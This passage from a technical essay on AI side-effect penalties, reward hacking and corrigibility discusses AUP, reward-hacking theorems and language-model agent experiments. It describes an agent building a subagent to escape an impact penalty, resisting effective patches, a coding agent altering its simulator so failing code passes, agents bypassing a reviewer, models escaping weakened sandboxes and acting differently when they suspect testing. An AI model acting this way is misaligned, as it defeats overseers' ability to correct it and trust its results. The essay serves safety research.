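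A penalty can therefore detect a subagent without a definition of what a subagent is, but the agent may still build one, as it built the helper in the tank example.

### Measuring the agent's own goal

Turner's first repair in 2020 was meant to remove the agent's motive for building a subagent by replacing the other goals with the agent's own task. A subagent that keeps the agent's measured ability constant would then also keep the agent from getting better at the task. Turner acknowledged that an agent might still build one to smooth out small fluctuations in its measured ability, but he thought there were easier ways to do that.

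Armstrong found a way around this too, using a problem that another commenter had noticed. Suppose the agent needs N turns to build the subagent, and building it is close to the best way to achieve the agent's task. The agent first writes the subagent's program. If the subagent is finished in N turns, it holds the agent back for one turn and then pursues the task. If it is finished in N + 1 turns, it starts on the task immediately.

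Suppose N is 5 and the subagent then needs 9 turns to finish the task. If the agent keeps building, the task is finished after 15 turns (5 building, 1 wasted and 9 for the subagent). If the agent pauses for a turn, building ends on turn 6 and the total is still 15. The expected reward is 0.860 in both cases, so building is no better than a no-op and the penalty is zero. The reward would be 0.869 without the wasted turn, which therefore reduces the agent's reward by about 1%. Once the subagent exists, the agent does nothing and incurs no further penalty.

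Under Turner's formula, an agent that loses nothing by idling will idle, so an exact tie between building and pausing could stop the project. The construction therefore works only if some other plan is slightly better for the task, which is compatible with Armstrong's assumption that building is only close to the best.

Turner basically agreed with Armstrong that the underlying problem is an agent's ability to restrict its own future actions, but he saw this as a design flaw rather than a sign that the penalty needs human values. He thought the remaining weakness was in how the formula measures inaction. He wondered whether another design would avoid the incentive, and he didn't expect the problem to doom AUP.

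Another commenter suggested that a strong initial penalty would stop the agent from ever becoming able to build a powerful subagent. Armstrong replied that the agent has that potential from the start, and that his construction turns it into actual power without triggering the penalty. If he is right, Turner's method of gradually weakening the penalty loses its guarantee, because such a subagent could be catastrophic and still have little measured impact.

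### Later answers

The game that Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli described in 2022 addresses part of the problem. Armstrong's subagents make promises about situations that never occur, such as the agent suddenly pursuing the red goal. In the game, the designer reveals a goal at a random time, and the agent then has to pursue it. A subagent that only appeared to preserve the agent's options would reduce the agent's reward after the reveal. But because the game rewards an agent for being able to pursue many goals, it protects against losses of ability without discouraging gains, the same two halves that Armstrong's analysis separated.

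In Overman and Bayati's more recent method, separate overseers score each action. An agent can't lower those scores just by immobilizing itself, unless the overseers judge it by what it could do next. But the method's penalty still compares each action with a cautious one, so once an agent has built a subagent, it can avoid further penalties by always taking the cautious action. The overseers therefore have to recognize the danger while the agent is building the subagent.

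Armstrong's case is mathematically strong but gives little evidence of how often an agent would find such a plan. He designed the worlds and wrote the subagents' programs by hand, and no learning system discovered them. In the 2020 discussion, Krakovna said she believed he was working on a playable version of these grid worlds. She also wanted a test without subagents, in which an agent could put a strawberry on a plate, do so while taking over the world, or do nothing. At some strength, a sound penalty should make the agent deliver the strawberry without taking over the world, but she suspected that Turner's formula, as it was strengthened, would switch the agent straight from taking over to doing nothing.

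## When a sequence of patches can end

An agent passes Krakovna's strawberry test if, at some strength of the penalty, its best plan is both useful and harmless. The same idea gives an exact condition for when patching is finished. Suppose the option set is fixed and the agent always takes the highest-scoring plan. Let R(x) be the task reward of plan x and d(x) the change that the penalty measures, and let y be the acceptable plan with the highest score. Patching has succeeded when

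R(x) − β·d(x) < R(y) − β·d(y)

for every harmful plan x. Rearranged, the condition is

d(x) > d(y) + (R(x) − R(y))/β

The penalty therefore only has to register enough change to cancel the harmful plan's advantage on the task. In the tank example, y is the careful plan, with a reward of 6 and a measured change of 1. With β = 1, the condition works out as follows:

| Harmful plan | Task reward | Change the penalty must exceed | Change measured after both patches | Condition met? |
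|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: act directly | 10 | 5 | 8 | Yes |
| B: delay the harm | 9.5 | 4.5 | 8 | Yes |
| C: use a person | 9 | 4 | 8 | Yes |
| E: build a helper | 9.2 | 4.2 | 2 | No |

Patching was finished for the first agent, which didn't know about plan E, and unfinished for its more capable replacement.

### A limit on the number of rounds

Suppose n harmful plans score at least as well as y, and each patch pushes at least one of them below y without raising any harmful plan from below y to y's score or higher. The number of harmful plans that score at least as well as y then falls by at least one per round, so patching ends within n rounds. The tank example takes the full n rounds. Three harmful plans beat the careful plan at the start, and the original penalty and its two patches each pushed one below it.

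The limit is often too large to be useful. An agent that chooses among ten actions for twenty steps has 10²⁰ plans, which is far too many to patch one at a time. But if each patch removes half of the remaining harmful plans, 67 rounds are enough even if nearly all the plans are harmful. The number of rounds depends on how many harmful plans each patch covers. A ban on breaking white vases covers very few, while a penalty that counts delayed harm covers plans that delay harm with timers of many different lengths.

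Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) similarly argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that designers can typically patch a failure once they have identified it, but that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that the code still passes. Designers could forbid both changes in advance only if they anticipated them.

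### How the limit can fail

A patch can raise one harmful plan's score while lowering another's. It can also lower the acceptable plan's score, so that a harmful plan scores highest again. Repairs to the baseline did both, which is why researchers returned to an earlier version. Designers can prevent some of this by listing every harmful plan they have found and checking each new version against the list. But the old version may have excluded harmful plans that nobody noticed, and the list won't include those.

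*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) presents a method that automates the cycle for reward functions in general. The method trains an agent on a flawed reward function and compares its behavior with that of a reference policy, such as one copied from a few human demonstrations. It then learns a correction from judgments about which behavior is better, mostly lowering rewards that were too high, and repeats the cycle.

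They proved that if a round leaves the agent's policy unchanged, that policy is at least as good as the reference policy by the designers' true standard. The repaired reward already matches every comparison between the two, so if the reference policy were better, the agent would have changed its policy. The proof assumes error-free judgments that cover every pair of possible runs from the two policies. It doesn't show that the agent's policy ever stops changing or rule out a third policy that exploits the repaired reward.

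In four simulated tasks, with judgments generated from a known true reward, policies trained on the repaired rewards beat the reference policy every time. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then trained agents on the repaired rewards for longer than they had during the repairs. Performance held steady or improved in a traffic task and a pandemic task, but it eventually got worse in a task about giving insulin to a diabetic patient, so the repairs to the insulin reward were good enough only up to a certain amount of optimization.

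A larger option set causes the same problem, because each new harmful plan that beats y adds to n. But a more capable agent may also find better acceptable plans. Suppose the agent that thinks of the helper also thinks of a faster filter, with a task reward of 9 and a harm of 1. It scores 8, which beats the helper's 7.2 without another patch. So patching can end even if the penalty keeps undercounting the harm of some new plans, as long as the acceptable plans improve fast enough.

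The limit also applies only to the number of rounds, so the total damage can still be large. If the designers learn about each gap only after the agent has used it, the agent does 8 units of harm with each of the valve, the timer and the worker before it settles on the filter. That adds up to 24 units, even though the sequence ends within the limit. Later patches don't help if the river can't recover from the first 8 units.

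Finally, the designers must be able to make the next patch, and an agent that plans across several tanks may have a reason to prevent it. Suppose the agent's current penalty counts only immediate harm, so the timer plan scores 9.5. If the designers patch only the delay, the agent will switch to the worker plan, which scores 9 under the current penalty, so it expects to lose 0.5 points per tank. If they patch both gaps, it will switch to the filter, which scores 5, and lose 4.5 points per tank. The agent therefore has the strongest reason to resist the most effective patches.

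On Arbital, Yudkowsky grants that the heroin story might not end in disaster if the AI kept checking new plans with its users, hid nothing from the programmers, let them edit it and did nothing disastrous in the meantime. He wouldn't want to rely on all of those conditions holding.

### When only inaction is left

The condition can also hold when the agent does nothing, which is an acceptable plan with a score of 0. In the tank example, every other plan scores below 0 once β is above 6, so the condition holds but the tank stays full. Designers therefore need a second condition, R(y) − β·d(y) > 0, where y is a plan that does the task.

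Patching can end with an agent that does nothing useful. A patch that counts too many changes as side effects lowers the scores of safe plans as well as harmful ones, and after several such patches, no useful plan may score above zero. The agent will still pass every test for harm, so designers also have to check that it gets something done.

### An unlimited option set

If the option set has no limit, designers can't check the plans one by one. They could still finish if the penalty never fell below a fixed share of the true harm. Let h(x) be the harm that plan x really does, and suppose that

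d(x) ≥ c·h(x)

for every plan x, where c is a constant above zero. Let T be the largest possible task reward, and call a plan harmful if it does at least H units of harm. Every harmful plan then scores at most T − β·c·H, however the agent causes the harm. Patching is over if the acceptable plan scores more than that.

In the tank example, T is 10 and H is 8. If the penalty always registers at least half of the harm, a harmful plan scores at most 10 − 4β, while the careful plan scores 6 − β. The careful plan therefore wins whenever β is above 4/3, and it beats doing nothing as long as β is below 6. With the best choice of β, it would be enough for the penalty to register any share of the harm above about 21%. The helper escaped at β = 1 because the penalty registered only a quarter of its harm. Since a quarter is above 21%, a larger β would have stopped it.

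This guarantee covers plans that nobody has thought of. Turner's method for setting the scale relies in the same way on the assumption that catastrophic plans have at least ten times the measured impact of reasonable ones.

To prove the inequality, though, designers have to know something about h, even if only an upper limit on harm. For example, if all the harm from the tank had to pass through its outlet pipe, a penalty on the flow through that pipe could be enough. But this penalty relies on a model of how harm happens, and the model is wrong if the tank also gives off poisonous fumes. Penalizing every change avoids the need for such a model, but it also raises the penalty for the acceptable plan. If the penalty becomes the same for every plan, as in Yudkowsky's example of an AI that knows it affects everything, no value of β separates the good plans from the bad ones.

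Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, show what a formal model of severe harm might contain. They use two reference points. The baseline value is how well things would go, by people's own preferences, if nobody deployed the agent. The orthogonal value is how well things would go if events were unrelated to those preferences, for example if the state of the world were random at every step. Writing these as V₀ and V₁, they call a performance V catastrophic to degree η, a number from 0 to 1, if

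V ≤ η·V₁ + (1 − η)·V₀

In the small grid world, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so any performance at or below about 3.9, halfway between them, is catastrophic to degree 0.5. In a realistic world, a robot that breaks a vase falls below the baseline by only a tiny fraction of the gap between the two values. Both values depend on a probability distribution over what people might want, so a proof that a penalty covers a fixed share of harm in this sense would also need one.

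### Theorems about imperfect goals

A task reward minus a side-effect penalty is a proxy, a reward function that designers use in place of the true one they can't write down. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a proxy is completely safe to optimize. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if the two rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Otherwise the pair is unhackable, and switching to a policy that scores higher on the proxy never lowers the true reward.

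One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable, because the overlooked room is worth no more to the owner than either room that counts. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the two rooms.

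This safety depends on the robot having just eight plans, one for each set of rooms. Suppose it can also act at random. It could clean the bedroom and kitchen with 90% probability and otherwise clean nothing, which is worth 0.9 by the two-room proxy and 1.8 to the owner. Cleaning only the attic is worth 1 by both measures. The attic plan now scores higher on the proxy even though the owner would prefer the random plan, so the proxy has become hackable.

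Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. If the available policies include some policy together with every slight adjustment of its probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if either the proxy or the true reward rates every policy equally. The same holds when only policies that score close to the best are considered, because that set also includes slight adjustments. But for any finite set of policies that don't all behave the same way, there is an unhackable proxy that neither copies the true ranking nor rates every policy equally. This matches the difference between a fixed list of plans and an open-ended one, although the theorem doesn't provide a way to find such a proxy.

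Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward for a narrow task will always be hackable relative to people's broader values. This counts against the hope that a side-effect penalty can leave those values out. But their standard is much stricter than what patching needs in order to end. If the penalty ranks the timer above the valve when the valve is slightly less bad, the pair of rewards is hackable, but the misranking makes no difference as long as the filter ranks above both. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, and note that a hackable proxy is far from certain to lead to hacking. Their theorems also cover only finite environments and rewards that depend on the current state and action.

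*Correlated Proxies* (2024) compares the result with a base policy, which is a standard closer to what designers need. On this view, the failure to prevent occurs when the proxy correlates with the true reward under the base policy, but optimizing the proxy breaks that correlation and leaves people worse off than the base policy would have.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied goals that omit something people care about. In their model, people always prefer more of each of the world's attributes, but the robot's goal includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so the robot eventually has to reduce the omitted attributes to keep increasing the ones in its goal. They proved that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. They also worked out exactly when this must make people arbitrarily worse off.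 Roughly, it happens if states far enough away in any direction are either impossible or undesirable, and if some omitted attribute can fall low enough.

Their example is a system that recommends content and is judged by its ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value to people is the sum of these four values, whose squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the values start at 1, 7, 5 and 5, for a total of 18, and none can fall below 0. The system's goal includes only revenue and engagement.

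| What the system does | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Score on its own goal | Total value to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 18 |
| Maximizes its goal | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| Maximizes its goal but leaves the other attributes alone | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |

The last row shows what a perfect side-effect penalty would achieve. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the robot holds every omitted attribute constant, any gain on its goal is an equal gain for people. But the robot must know which attributes to hold constant, and they expected this to remain difficult because the set is presumably large and unknown.

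They also proved that a sequence of corrections can work when people can replace the robot's goal at regular intervals. If nothing is known about how the robot will behave, the safest choice is to switch it off immediately, which gains nothing. People can do better if the robot is efficient, meaning it sacrifices an omitted attribute only when doing so helps its goal. They can then give it a goal made up of the attributes that matter most at the moment, and every gain on that goal is a real gain as long as the world stays close to its current state. If they update the goal before the world changes too much, each round makes things better. If the robot also holds the omitted attributes constant in each round, the sequence converges on the best possible state.

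This is the clearest proof that repeated correction can end well, and the n-round limit needs the same assumptions. The robot has to change the world slowly compared with how fast people respond, and it can't interfere with their corrections. People also have to know at every stage how much they care about each attribute. Over the whole sequence, they supply a large part of the model of harm that designers hoped to do without, though they never have to write everything down at once.

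How much information this takes is the subject of the main theorem in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Marklund and colleagues proved that if a very capable agent maximizes a fixed proxy and still stays above a safety threshold, then

I ≥ D/p

I is the amount of information, in bits, that the proxy carries about what people want. D measures the distance between the safety threshold and what the agent would achieve with a goal unrelated to people's preferences. Each outcome has an average probability, across possible environments, that an agent aiming at it could bring it about, and p is the highest of these averages. For example, if the safety threshold is 0.5 and an unrelated goal achieves about 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the designers then have to supply at least 2.3 million bits, or 2.3 million yes-or-no judgments.

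The proof assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. A second version allows groups of equally good outcomes, but Marklund and colleagues argue that the total information required would probably stay very large. A more important assumption for side-effect penalties is that the proxy doesn't depend on the environment, apart from what it reflects about people's preferences. A penalty with an inaction baseline does depend on the environment, because it compares the world with what would have happened without the agent. People have already shaped that world to suit themselves, so it contains information about their preferences that designers don't have to supply. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a sound side-effect penalty, but it suggests that the baseline would have to provide a great deal of information.

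The same paper proves a more hopeful result for weaker optimization. Even if a proxy can carry very little information, there is usually one that, combined with some limit on the agent's optimization, does better than any policy chosen without knowledge of the environment or people's preferences. Designers would still have to find that limit, just as they have to find the penalty's scale.

### Nayebi's ranked objectives

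Nayebi designed the five ranked objectives to make an agent corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down. The agent maximizes

α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅

The first objective, U₁, rewards waiting for a person's approval before acting. The others, in order, are keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, having little impact and doing the task. The weights fall so steeply that no gain on the task can make up for a measurable loss on a safety objective.

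The fourth objective is a version of attainable utility preservation for an agent that can't see the whole state of the world:

U₄ = −(1/k)·Σᵢ |E₀[uᵢ] − E₁[uᵢ]|

Each of the k functions uᵢ scores states from 0 to 1. E₁[uᵢ] is the average score the agent expects after its action, and E₀[uᵢ] is the average in the comparison case. Nayebi lets the designer choose most of these functions, but suggests including one for whether the off-switch is still reachable and one for whether the agent's objectives are unchanged.

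For a game with one round, Nayebi proved that the best policy always waits for approval, leaves the off-switch alone, tells the truth and has no measured impact, and pursues the task only as far as these allow. The proof requires bounded task rewards and large enough gaps between the weights. If the person also shuts the agent down whenever its action looks worse than stopping, and shutdown itself does no harm on average, the result is at least as good for people as no action.

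A theorem for many rounds allows for errors in learning and planning. It limits the probability that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or takes a step with measured impact. But it requires the learned objectives to be nearly right in every possible situation, not just on average. In the tank example, the penalty misses 6 of the helper's 8 units, so the theorem would not cover an agent with that penalty. The proof shows that accurate objectives produce safe behavior, but not that the learned objectives are accurate. In the 2025 version, Nayebi acknowledges this and says the remaining risk depends on data coverage and the quality of evaluation.

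The theorem for many rounds also requires the safety margins to be larger than 2Sγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and S is the sum of the four safety weights and the largest weighted task reward. This condition is much more restrictive than it looks. The margin for low impact is less than α₄, while S is more than four times α₄ because the other three safety weights are larger. So γ must be below 1/9, which means the agent must value a reward one step later less than a ninth as much as an immediate one. The limit on the probability of failure also grows quickly with the number of rounds. For ten rounds, it multiplies the error, relative to the safety margins, by more than 400 million. A better proof might relax these conditions, but this one gives little assurance about an agent that plans ahead.

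Designers also had to patch the fourth objective. The 2025 version used the agent's current belief about the world as its baseline, so it could penalize the agent for changes that would have happened anyway. The version published in February 2026 uses the stepwise inaction baseline instead. It still looks only one step ahead, so it misses a timer on the valve unless one of the functions uᵢ reflects what the timer will do.

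Strict ranking also makes it easier for patching to leave inaction as the only option. An agent with these objectives would propose doing nothing rather than breaking eggs for an omelette, because no task reward outweighs a measurable impact. For cases where the smallest possible impact is tiny, Nayebi suggests in the 2026 version ignoring any impact below a threshold. This change could allow the omelette, but also any harmful plan whose impact stays below the threshold.

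To handle subagents, the proposal requires any new agent started through a special action to inherit all five objectives. If the agent instead uses ordinary actions to build a machine, only the other safety objectives could prevent it. Armstrong's rolling boulder example suggests that the rule would be hard to extend to such machines.

Nayebi also proved that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever do something unsafe. This means nobody can build a universal test for whether patching is finished, but it doesn't rule out a proof for a particular design. Checking a limited number of steps is feasible, although an agent could cause harm after the check ends. The 2025 version presents the framework as implementable, while the 2026 version calls it a complete formal solution for the off-switch game and warns that it isn't ready to use with current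 language models.

### Testing with bait

Designers want to learn whether a penalty has a gap without letting the agent do harm. One proposal is to take an agent that cares only about the next few steps and offer it a huge reward that it can reach only through a high-impact plan. Ordinary tasks earn between 0 and 1 point, and blowing up the moon earns a million. The agent receives its reward only if its measured impact stays below 1.

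If the impact measure works, every plan for blowing up the moon has a measured impact of at least 1, so the agent ignores the bait. If the measure has a gap, the agent will try to exploit it as soon as it finds a plan with more than a one in a million chance of success, because the expected reward is then higher than anything it could earn from ordinary work. Its first attempt will almost certainly fail, but it will reveal the gap to the designers. The agent has to be short-sighted because one that cared about the distant future would do better to wait for a more reliable plan.

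This addresses the problem of harm done before anyone sees the gap, because each failed attempt lets the designers patch the measure with little harm done. The cutoff on impact also matters. If the designers instead subtracted the impact from the reward, a bait of a million points could outweigh even an accurate penalty, and the agent would take it even though the measure had no gap.

The test relies on the agent improving gradually. If its best chance of success jumps from one in a million to 90% between two steps, its first attempt will probably succeed. The proposed safeguard is to limit how much the agent can observe at each step, so that it can't learn too much at once. Even a failed attempt might do damage, such as wrecking a launch site while trying to blow up the moon.

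A passed test is also weaker evidence than a failed one. The agent may ignore the bait because the measure is sound, or because it hasn't yet found the gap. The second explanation is more likely if the agent is short-sighted. If it plans ten steps ahead and a subagent takes fifty steps to build, it won't build one during the test, but an agent that plans further ahead could do so later. The bait also tests only plans that lead to one particular prize. A penalty might register an explosion on the moon and still miss a slow leak into a river. Designers would have to repeat the test with different kinds of bait, and again each time the agent became more capable.

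## What trained models show

The tank example assumes an agent that scores every plan and takes the best one. Turner came to think this describes most trained models poorly. In the kind of reinforcement learning he had in mind, the training algorithm uses the reward, a number, to adjust a neural network. Actions that led to a high reward become more likely in similar situations, and actions that led to a low one become less likely. The network doesn't need to represent the reward or compare plans by it.

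One of his examples is an AI whose trainer presses a button to reward it for putting trash in a can. Training strengthens whatever led to the reward, such as spotting trash and grabbing it. The AI might later work out that the button produces reward and still not press it, because training has only strengthened behavior that puts trash away.

Turner limited this claim to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the network's behavior directly and don't have it search through predicted outcomes. An agent that calculates the total reward of several plans before acting could still pursue reward. *when is reward ever the optimization target* includes the objection that the claim fails even for policy-gradient methods, because of meta-learning. A network trained on many tasks can develop an inner learning procedure, which may search for whatever earns reward in a new task. Turner has also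 become less confident about language models. They are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen any existing reasoning about reward.

Even if Turner is right, training can teach an agent to use a gap in the penalty that it never looked for. Suppose designers train the tank agent with a penalty that misses delayed harm. If the agent happens to set a timer during training, it earns 9.5 instead of the careful plan's 5, and the algorithm makes it more likely to set one again. Eventually the agent may set a timer every time. Turner accepts that models often find unintended ways to earn reward. His argument is about whether they want reward for its own sake.

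Unlike an exact optimizer, this agent has to try the timer before it can learn to use it. If it sets a timer in 1 of every 10,000 runs, it has about a 10% chance of doing so at least once in 1,000 runs and an almost 100% chance in 100,000. It might never build a helper by chance, since that takes many correct steps in a row. Designers may therefore have fewer gaps to patch than the tank example suggests. But unused gaps are still open, and a language model that already knows about timers doesn't need to discover them by accident.

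### A penalty that worked in SafeLife

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested attainable utility preservation (AUP) in much larger worlds than the earlier grid worlds. It used SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell on a grid lives or dies depending on how many living neighbors it has. The agent moves around the grid and can create or destroy adjacent cells. It earns reward for creating gray cells in marked areas or for removing red cells. The reward does not depend on green cells, which form patterns that the agent can easily disrupt.

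The side-effect score, which the agent never receives, compares the green cells at the end of a run with how they would have developed naturally. The score is 0 if the agent never disturbs the cells and rises by about 4 for each pattern the agent disturbs.

AUP needs at least one other goal, and writing sensible goals for such a large world would be hard. The agent therefore explored at random for 100,000 steps while a second network learned to compress what the agent saw into a single number. The other goal was to make that number high. The agent spent a million steps learning how well it could achieve that goal. It then trained on the task reward minus the AUP penalty, usually for 3.9 million steps. The researchers compared it with an agent trained on the task reward alone. Both agents used PPO, a policy-gradient method of the kind Turner later wrote about.

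| Task | AUP's side effects, compared with no penalty | AUP's reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create gray cells (easy version) | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Create gray cells among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Create gray cells while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

Turner and colleagues also tried a simple penalty on any difference from the starting state. The agent with this penalty caused fewer side effects than the AUP agent in the second and third tasks but earned less reward. When yellow cells appeared at random, it usually earned nothing, because the world kept changing no matter what it did.

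AUP's results depended heavily on its settings. In a separate comparison on the easy task, the default penalty roughly halved side effects, from 4.25 to 2.19, and kept 98% of the reward. A penalty five times as strong cut side effects to 0.99 but reduced the reward from 30.9 to 12.1. At fifty times the default strength, the agent stopped moving. Using eight other goals instead of one reduced the reward to 0.2, which surprised the researchers because extra goals had helped in the small grid worlds.

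A single number leaves out most of a SafeLife world, so the penalty probably had large gaps. For example, destroying some green patterns may hardly have changed how well the agent could achieve its other goal. An agent that understood the penalty could have looked for such patterns, but this agent learned by trial and error over a few million steps and had only a few kinds of action. It also earned nothing from destroying green cells unless that helped with its task.

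The researchers scored the agents mainly on the levels used in training. When every run used a new level, AUP reduced side effects by only about a fifth. The researchers also didn't keep the penalty fixed while making the agent more capable, which would have tested Yudkowsky's argument. The SafeLife results therefore show that an imperfect penalty can prevent a lot of accidental damage, but not that it can withstand an agent searching for gaps in it. Turner and colleagues warned developers not to rely blindly on even a well-tested penalty.

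### Agents that do each other favors

Language models start with far more knowledge than the SafeLife agent, so they have more ways to respond to a penalty. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein penalized one kind of harm and recorded what language-model agents did instead.

In their main experiment, two agents, Alice and Bob, work on separate tasks in a shared code repository. Each agent owns some files and can edit only those. If Alice needs a change to one of Bob's files, she is supposed to ask a reviewer, who responds during the first two tasks but not during the next ten. Bob can still make the change without review, which the researchers call a favor. He earns nothing for it, because each agent gets points only for its own work, at 10 points per test passed.

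Some of the tasks are traps, in which the obvious change breaks a service owned by a team with no agent present. For example, Alice's service might need to handle 1,000 items per page when the shared limit is 100. Raising the shared limit changes it for everybody, but adding a separate limit for her service does no harm. Every trap has a safe solution like this.

Across four models, the agents did at least one favor in 58.8% of runs, and 43.7% of favors on trap tasks harmed an absent team. The harmful share was between 25% and 75% for the GPT, DeepSeek and Gemini models, but at most 1.4% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which often found the safe solution.

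The researchers then tested three ways of reducing the harm, each on 200 trap tasks and only with GPT-6-Luna. The harm penalty was a scoring rule in the prompt, so it didn't retrain the model. Both agents lost 10 points for each of the absent teams' tests that failed, and they saw a running record of their losses. The other two methods deducted no points. Raw feedback listed the failed tests and the files responsible, and causal feedback also identified the exact edit that caused the failure.

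The table converts the reported percentages into numbers of favors.

| Condition | Favors | Harmful favors | Safe favors | Share of favors that did harm | Tasks the requester completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 155 | 68 | 87 | 43.9% | 77.5% |
| Harm penalty | 141 | 34 | 107 | 24.1% | 70.5% |
| Raw feedback | 165 | 42 | 123 | 25.5% | 83.0% |
| Causal feedback | 174 | 36 | 138 | 20.7% | 83.5% |

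The penalty halved the number of harmful favors, mostly because agents chose safer changes, such as a separate page limit. Agents also did favors on fewer tasks (70.5%, down from 77.5%), but that drop alone would have left about 62 harmful favors. The penalty also stopped some harmless help. In one case, the owner safely extended how long a single service kept its logs when there was no penalty, but with the penalty it only endorsed the change and left it to the missing reviewer.

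In this test, telling the agents what they had broken (causal feedback) worked about as well as taking away points, and it didn't discourage favors. It left 36 harmful favors, compared with 34 under the penalty, a difference too small to mean much with one model and 20 runs. Requesters also completed more of their tasks with causal feedback.

Measured harm therefore shrank, but it is harder to tell whether some of it moved elsewhere. The study used the same tests to trigger the penalty and to measure harm, so it would have missed any new harm those tests didn't cover.

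In one example, several services shared a queue with a stated capacity of 1,200 messages per second, or 120 for each unit of capacity they had reserved. Without the penalty, the owner gave one service four more units, which left every service with less per unit. With the penalty, the agents also raised the stated capacity to 1,680, which brought the figure back to 120. Choudhury and colleagues count this as a safe favor but point out that there is no evidence the extra capacity exists. If nobody adds it, the other services would still slow down. The agents may have meant this as a real fix, but an agent looking for the nearest unblocked strategy could have made the same edit.

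A separate experiment, in which researchers told agents to send requests only to the reviewer, shows movement more clearly. Without this rule, GPT-6-Luna did favors on 172 of 200 tasks, 69 after a direct request and 103 volunteered by owners. With the rule, direct requests stopped completely, but owners could still read messages to the reviewer in a shared channel, and they volunteered 122 favors. The 19 additional volunteered favors replaced just over a quarter of the requested ones. The share of favors on trap tasks that did harm hardly changed, from 44.7% to 44.4%.

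Favors ended entirely when a rule limited agents to the changes their own tasks needed, but requesters then couldn't finish their work. In a smaller comparison, keeping the reviewer available left agents little need to get around the review process. Favors also ended, and requesters completed 93% of their tasks instead of 54%.

An exact maximizer in Bob's position would have had no reason to help, because the owner earned nothing for a favor and could lose points for a harmful one. Yet owners did favors on 70.5% of tasks under the penalty, even though the prompt told them to maximize their points. Favors stopped when owners had 4 turns per task instead of 15, but returned on 87% of tasks when owners were told to help. These agents seem to have acted more from a general tendency to help than from a search for points, which fits Turner's view better than the exact optimizer in the tank example.

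### Caution that attached to tool names

Trained models can also fail where a learned habit stops applying. *Small agents should know what their tools do* trained small language models as office assistants that could read email, schedule meetings and delete events. The researchers labeled each tool by its effect. A "destructive" tool does something irreversible, and the assistant must get the user's confirmation before using it. The researchers used these labels to create training examples and check the results, but most versions of the model never saw the labels.

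With the office tools, the original model made 94 destructive calls without confirmation in 498 tasks, and a trained version made none. The researchers then gave the models online-shopping tools that were not used in training. Paying, canceling an order and requesting a refund counted as destructive.

| Version of the model | Destructive calls without confirmation in 547 shop tasks | Shop tasks completed |
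|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7 | 74.4% |
| Trained on office tasks | 24 | 82.6% |
| Also shown the effect labels, with some tools renamed | 19 | 83.9% |
| Also trained to decline when the needed tool is missing | 42 | 77.9% |
| Also trained to decline when the available tools don't fit | 64 | 73.9% |

Training made the model more capable in the shop but less careful. It had learned to ask before using particular office tools, but this habit didn't fully carry over to tools with other names. Showing it the labels helped only slightly, and the drop in violations per task wasn't statistically significant. Changing the tools was enough to create a gap, without the model having to search for one.

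The last version shows that a patch for one fault can make another worse. Office training had made the model too ready to use tools that didn't fit a request, so the researchers added examples of declining. On a separate benchmark, the model then correctly declined 89.6% of such requests, up from 75.0%. But in the shop, destructive calls without confirmation rose from 24 to 64. The model often issued refunds without asking, and its success on refunds for delivered orders fell from 86% to 5%.

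The researchers also tried to make specific bad actions less likely, such as issuing a separate call for each item when a single call could handle them all. After that, success at adding several items to a cart in the shop fell from 96% to 30%. Suppressing the bad action damaged useful behavior that resembled it, whereas an exact optimizer would have switched to the best action still allowed.

### What a fall in one measured behavior can establish

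Better results on a safety test can also be hard to interpret. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks an AI agent can reach. Suppose designers test two models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and the older model reaches outside it in 40% of scenarios and the newer one in 4%.

The newer model clearly does this much less often in those scenarios, but the figures don't show why, or whether related behavior also became rarer. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test that gives models routine tasks and places something useful outside a weakened sandbox. Recent Claude models still reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, though they then misbehaved far less often than earlier models. A designer who looked only at what models did outside the sandbox could miss how often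 they reached outside it.

A newer model may also suspect more often that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic audits in which investigators examined a model's internal activity as well as its answers. They found evidence in 43% of the audit transcripts that Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let that affect an important choice, compared with 35% for the earlier Mythos 5.1.

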